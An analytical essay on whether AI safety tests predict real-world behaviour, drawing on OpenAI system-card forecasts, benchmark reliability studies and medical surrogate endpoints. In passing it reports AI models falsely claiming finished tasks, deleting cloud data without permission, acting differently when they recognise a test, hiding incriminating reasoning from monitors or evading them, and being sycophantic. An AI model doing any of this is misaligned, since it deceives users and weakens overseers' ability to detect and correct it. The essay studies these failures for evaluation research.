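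Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. By one measure, their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. Old chat logs contain few situations where such failures happen. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, so the experiment does not show how accurate such forecasts would be for a full agent's work.

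Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 checked each model's answers to 10,000 prompts for misalignment, without a list of categories to look for. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

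This is surprising, because WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary requests. One possible explanation is that answers to everyday questions reflect a broad safety tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. If so, simple tests on ordinary conversations could replace more elaborate ones. A more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much help in predicting rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is right, and Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor fits either explanation.

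The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Newer models did better on both measures, and two measures that improve over time will rank old and new models similarly even if they are otherwise unrelated. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, but 11 models are too few for that. Sheahan and Carroll also had to use release dates to identify some models in the Petri chart.

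They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and may share the bias. The correlation of 0.973 with Petri is an agreement between two indicators, because Petri is itself a test. The correlations with real ChatGPT rates, 0.57 and 0.65, are better evidence of what WildChat can predict.

### Forecasts in later system cards

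OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, used the simulation to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, would behave with ChatGPT users. It compared a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5, so that faults in the simulated environment would affect both. It forecast about the same overall rate of forbidden content as before. Within that total, sexual content would rise by 40 per cent, to about 70 in 100,000 answers, and poor responses on mental health would fall by roughly 40 per cent, to about 20 in 100,000. OpenAI called a change significant if chance would produce one as large less than 10 per cent of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. Up to one in every ten categories tested could therefore show a significant change by chance.

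The Challenging Prompts results in the same card differ from the simulation's. The share of acceptable answers rose slightly on sexual content, from 94.4 to 94.8 per cent, but fell on gore from 80.0 to 70.8 per cent, while the simulation showed no significant change in gore. Real rates for GPT-5.6 Sol would show which indicator was right.

OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 either, because it had changed the simulation so much that they were no longer comparable with the real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority. It also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. This shows that the simulated environment had become fairly realistic, but it does not test any of the difficulties of forecasting a different model's behaviour.

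In one informal success, a simulation that replayed staff's coding tasks indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real use inside the company. It gave no figures for the comparison, and some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not purely a forecast.

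OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra reports another simulation of staff's coding tasks. In 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the monitor relies partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see.

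Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which came from several models. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the result, but dropping those tasks cannot remove cases in which a model's awareness did not appear in its reasoning.

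The Astra card's sections on safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT conversations and no comparison of the GPT-5.6 forecasts with what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, lists Challenging Prompts under model safety but no forecast. Challenging Prompts is still a standard part of OpenAI's cards, although its predictive record is weaker than the simulation's. The only detailed public check of the simulation's forecasts on a new model is still the one for GPT-5.4.

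### Very rare failures

Making a simulation more realistic doesn't help it detect failures too rare to appear in its sample. For OpenAI's simulation, those are failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. It would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. WildChat is even more limited, because a failure that never appears in 100,000 replayed conversations could still have a true rate as high as 3 in 100,000.

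Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a failure is likely and then correcting for the selection. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and only in discussions of one subject, which make up one conversation in 1,000. Within that subject it occurs once in 10,000 conversations, so replaying 100,000 of them would produce about ten cases, and dividing the rate by 1,000 would give the overall figure. But this requires knowing which conversations are likely to contain the failure. If a new model fails while doing something that earlier models could not do, the old conversations may contain no examples to replay.

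## How to test an indicator before relying on it

Medicine has relied on intermediate indicators for much longer than AI safety has, and statisticians have developed methods for testing them. These indicators, called surrogate endpoints, are measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that a trial uses in place of how patients feel or how long they live. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20 and 78 per cent of trials use one as their main result.

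### The arrhythmia trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Drugs that suppress the extra beats seemed likely to save lives, and US regulators approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing that assumption in 1987. It randomly assigned patients whose extra beats had already decreased on one of three drugs to receive either that drug or a placebo. The indicator, the frequency of extra beats, had therefore improved in everyone who went on to receive a drug.

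The organisers stopped the tests of flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, in 1989. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) (Journal Watch, 1991). According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a second trial tested the remaining drug and also ended early because of higher mortality.

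Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe three ways a surrogate can mislead. It may be correlated with the outcome without causing it. It may be only one of several causes, so changing it makes little difference. Or the treatment may do harm in a way the surrogate does not measure, as the arrhythmia drugs did.

### Prentice's criteria and evidence from many trials

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the outcome in a trial. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, puts his criteria as four conditions:

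- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The arrhythmia drugs fail the last condition because they affected survival in ways other than suppressing extra beats. For an AI model, the condition would require that two training methods with the same test score also produce the same rate of misbehaviour. Lai and colleagues' two reward models failed it because their accuracy was almost equal, but only one of them made the policy collapse.

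*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the last condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few surrogates capture everything a treatment does. The condition is also hard to check in one trial. A small trial may find no remaining treatment effect simply because it has too few patients to detect one.

Statisticians therefore began to combine trials. For each trial, they calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the outcome, then measure how well the first predicts the second. Comparing patients within a trial isn't enough, because those with better surrogate values may live longer even if improving the surrogate would not help them. Similarly, taller children read better than shorter ones because they are older, but a drug that made children grow would not improve their reading. Most of the correlations in AI safety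 compare existing models, so they could mislead in the same way. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues came closer to trial evidence by deliberately changing the bias of word embeddings and measuring the effect on applications that used them.

Combining trials also lets researchers estimate how much a surrogate must improve to predict a real benefit. Suppose that across many safety-training methods, each extra point on a test has come with 0.5 fewer failures per 1,000 conversations. Suppose also that a forecast for a new method could be wrong by 5 failures per 1,000 in either direction. The new method would have to raise the score by more than 10 points before a developer could be confident of any reduction in failures. Medical statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect.

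Drug regulators often approve drugs without such evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates, in which 61 per cent had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival. For chronic diseases other than cancer, MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that researchers found no analysis combining trials for 59 per cent of the surrogates they checked. Surrogates also tend to make treatments look more effective. In one comparison cited by Weir and Taylor, trials that used surrogates found effects 28 to 48 per cent larger than trials that measured what mattered to patients.

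### What carries over to AI

AI researchers can run some of these comparisons more easily than doctors can, because they can copy a model, train each copy differently and test all the copies on the same conversations, without risk to a patient.

However, there are few models to study, and many are related. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) had results for 81 models, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers with at least eight models each. Two versions of the same model are also much less informative than two unrelated models.

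Models also change quickly, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports that companies' public documents do not consistently identify which version users are getting or which changes would lead to new tests. Even in medicine, evidence may not apply to new cases. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions.

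Finally, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that has no close parallel in counting heartbeats. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such a model's good behaviour is consistent with several different underlying aims. More results from the same kind of test would not show which aim the model has.

### Measuring the noise

The six checks below start with the simplest. An indicator that fails an early one is not ready for the later ones.

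The first test is to measure the same model several times with nothing changed, then again with a different but equally reasonable grader or set of prompts. The indicator fails if these scores differ by as much as the scores of the models people want to compare.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports how much results varied between runs of a Norwegian safety test in which one language model questions another and a third grades the conversation. For models with normal safety training, a single run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the result of ten runs. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though part of that improvement was automatic because the nine runs were among the ten. One run would not have been enough to detect the differences of 5 to 20 points that the researchers were looking for.

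Repeating a test removes only some of the noise in its scores. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 coding problems and could not reliably tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14 per cent. The remaining uncertainty came from the choice of problems, and only adding more problems could reduce it.

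The grader can matter more than either. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) graded answers to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' graders on each set. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own grader rated 97 per cent of answers unsafe, while another rated about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. The safest and least safe of the 13 models mostly kept their ranks under every combination of prompts and grader, but one model in the middle ranged over nine places.

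A stable score may still be uninformative. Stewart and colleagues examined four sets of harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item. The fourth, HarmBench, separated the models, but its single score combined several abilities. The researchers predicted individual results better by assuming three abilities (refusing direct requests, refusing requests buried in longer text, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted work) than by assuming one. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore have different weaknesses.

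### Systems whose true state is known

The next step is to try the indicator on systems that were deliberately built to be safe or unsafe, so their true state is known. The indicator fails if it does not distinguish between the two.

Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With adequate graders, their test separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.89. They also checked that scores depended more on the model under test than on the questioner or the grader. The smallest grader was unusable because it gave a mild rating or a pass to 44 per cent of the cases that a much stronger model rated severe.

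*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains why testers need both safe and unsafe models. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If a second team succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models but 85 per cent of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A published attack success rate does not show which kind of team produced it.

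Passing this check is necessary, but it is not strong evidence. Most developers need to detect subtler differences than the removal of all refusals, and Gautam and colleagues say their result does not prove that the score reflects safety in real use. *AuditBench* (2026) sets a harder task, using models that have hidden behaviours and instructions to avoid admitting to them. Success is informative only if real cases resemble the constructed ones, as with the artificial features that researchers used to check sparse autoencoders.

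### New information and new settings

An indicator should also add to what a developer already knows. Partial correlation is a quick way to check whether it adds anything beyond capability, but a forecast is a more direct test. The developer first predicts each model's failure rate from its capability and the previous model's failure rate, using a formula fitted only to earlier models, then adds the indicator and predicts again. If the errors do not shrink, the indicator has failed the test, however well it correlates with the outcome.

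The fourth check is to change the setting, for example by using other languages, longer conversations, different users or different tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a general claim about how an AI agent tends to behave requires results that hold across situations and across different software for connecting the model to its tools. The indicator fails if the models' ranking changes between settings. If the scores change but the ranking doesn't, the indicator may still be useful for ranking models, but developers will need a new threshold for each setting.

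Khan and Hadfield-Menell's data allow a modest version of this check. If a benchmark's fraud score measures something specific to fraud, it should agree more with another benchmark's fraud score than with the same benchmark's scores for privacy or hate. Only four of ten categories passed. Fraud and adult content did well, but privacy and political campaigning did not, so a good privacy score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good one on another.

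Comparing the test's prompts with real ones can also give an early warning. Kaur measured how similar the prompts in two popular attack benchmarks were to one another and to 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.057 between the benchmarks and the queries. This gap is unsurprising because most users are not attackers. A comparison with real attacks would matter more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

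### Optimisation and frozen forecasts

The fifth check is to optimise for the indicator deliberately, by training copies of a model to raise their scores by different amounts and measuring the outcome for each copy. Gao and colleagues did this with reward models. The indicator fails this check if the outcome stops improving or gets worse while the score continues to rise. The arrhythmia trial was a similar test, since doctors had chosen the drugs for their effect on extra heartbeats.

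Choosing the best-scoring version of a model is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a developer trains ten equally safe versions, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. A second test that wasn't used to choose the version would reveal this, and Kaur recommends that independent organisations keep such tests private.

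The last check is to predict real outcomes. Before release, the developer records the forecast rate, the grader version, the period and type of use it covers, the scoring rule and the baseline the forecast has to beat. These then stay fixed. When the outcomes arrive, the developer publishes the result for every category, including the misses, much as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The indicator fails if it does no better than the baseline over several releases.

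In medicine, Manyara and colleagues similarly advise anyone running a trial with a surrogate outcome to consider recording the true outcome as well, so that others can later check the surrogate against it. AI companies seldom publish enough information for such a check. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of tests.

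### What small samples can show

Even a carefully planned check may be inconclusive if it covers only a few models. The table shows how high an ordinary correlation must be to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Number of models | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

A correlation that barely reaches statistical significance is still very uncertain. With ten models and a correlation of 0.63, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.90. These figures also assume that the models are independent, so ten models from three companies provide less evidence than ten independent models.

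Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments has a much stricter standard. According to Weir and Taylor, it considers the evidence for a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval is at least 0.85. A researcher with ten models would need an observed correlation of about 0.96 to meet that standard. If the observed correlation were 0.90, the researcher would need about 86 models.

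Forecasts of direction also need a long record. Random guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of correctly predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall in four releases in a row. The chance falls below 5 per cent only with a fifth correct prediction.

Rare failures raise a different problem, because a test may find none at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of approximately

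p = 3/n

If a test finds no failures in 100,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.003 per cent. At that rate, a service that handled a billion similar conversations would have about 30,000 failures.

Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how common the failure would be, and disagrees with some critics who conclude from such figures that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a model has no failures on a test of 520 prompts, the odds that it fails 1 per cent of the time rather than 0.5 per cent fall by a factor of nearly 14, but the odds that it fails 0.1 per cent of the time rather than 0.05 per cent fall by a factor of only 1.3.

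Benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts, which makes a clean result weaker evidence. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the full set provides about as much information as 270 independent prompts.

### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that most lack features that would help with these checks. They describe their counts as indicative.

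| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tests only risks already known and defined | 81% |
| Relies mainly on pass-or-fail rates | 79% |
| Uses a fixed set of data | 89% |
| Tests single exchanges, not conversations | 68% |

Only two of the 210 looked for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

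The review looked at how the benchmarks were designed and did not measure how well they predict harm. A fixed test of single exchanges could still rank models correctly, as ImageNet did on close copies of its own task. But a fixed test is easier to optimise for, and a test of single exchanges cannot reveal a failure that appears only in long conversations.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm prompts and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones, and hateful requests are nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a public collection of conversations. Out of every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model would therefore answer an estimated 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful requests that it should have refused. The method assumes that the model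 fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which a test of predictive validity would have to establish.

### Whether tests of a model can predict its deployed behaviour

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a more fundamental objection. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

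where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the context, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight. In their example, two medical services use the same model. One passes a question about drug interactions straight to it. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it answers. A test of the model alone gives a single result, so it cannot show how both services will behave.

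They also tested three models with four sets of instructions and scored, from 0 to 2, how well the answers helped users check them. Instructions designed for this purpose raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. Without those instructions, the two models would have looked about equally good.

One objection is that only tests of models let researchers compare companies on equal terms. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a comparison is of limited use if it measures the wrong thing, and propose testing every model with the same few sets of instructions. Another objection is that companies already measure how their products perform in use. The reply is that measures such as clicks and returning users show whether a product meets the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on such measures.

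The argument also has a gap. If S and C affect behaviour, a test of M alone cannot determine how a model will behave, but it could still predict this fairly well. For example, if a company's software halved every model's failure rate, the models' ranking by failure rate would not change. The experiment with instructions is evidence against assuming that rankings stay the same, though it covered only three models and did not measure harm.

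OpenAI's deployment simulation is the best practical reply. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, which included much of S and C in the test, and they correctly predicted the direction of most large changes. Their result shows that a developer can include much of the deployment in a test before release, which is consistent with the claim that tests of a model *alone* are insufficient.

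### Outcomes that have never occurred

No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot measure how well any test score correlates with that outcome.

Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* shows that a safe agent and an unsafe one can give identical results in every behavioural test. This could happen if the unsafe agent would misbehave only when it controlled a real power grid, and no test created a situation that it treated as equivalent. If the tests do create such a situation, but only very rarely, the misbehaviour is as hard to find as any other rare failure.

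A larger set of ordinary prompts would not solve this. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no failures in 100,000 independent prompts cuts its odds against the lower rate by less than half. Skilled attackers may be much better at finding failures, but measuring their skill requires a model known to be dangerous in the relevant way. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, researchers have to build a substitute and assume that it resembles the real thing. Liu calls assumptions that connect tests to deployment "bridge assumptions". Limits on what an agent can do, or trustworthy evidence from inside the model, could help support them.

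Researchers can also study failures that are less serious and occur sooner than a catastrophe, such as an agent deleting data without permission or hiding its actions from a monitor. One confirmed case disproves a claim that a model never does such things. These failures can also show whether safeguards work and whether tests predict them. If an indicator cannot predict these failures, there is little reason to expect it to predict a catastrophe.

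If a worse outcome can happen only after an earlier one, the frequency of the earlier one can set an upper limit on the frequency of the worse one. For example, if a disaster can happen only after an agent has evaded its monitor, disasters cannot be more common than evasions. But this limit holds only if there is no other route to the disaster and researchers can count the evasions, which are by definition the cases the monitor missed. The limit may also be too loose to help, because a test that finds no evasions doesn't rule out many of them in a large service, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

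Weir and Taylor note that even non-fatal heart attacks can be a poor surrogate for death. In the arrhythmia trial, the drug and placebo groups had similar numbers of non-fatal heart problems, but more patients on the drugs died. Anyone who had counted only the non-fatal events would have concluded that the drugs were harmless. Similarly, a more capable AI model might cause no more minor incidents than its predecessor and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe.
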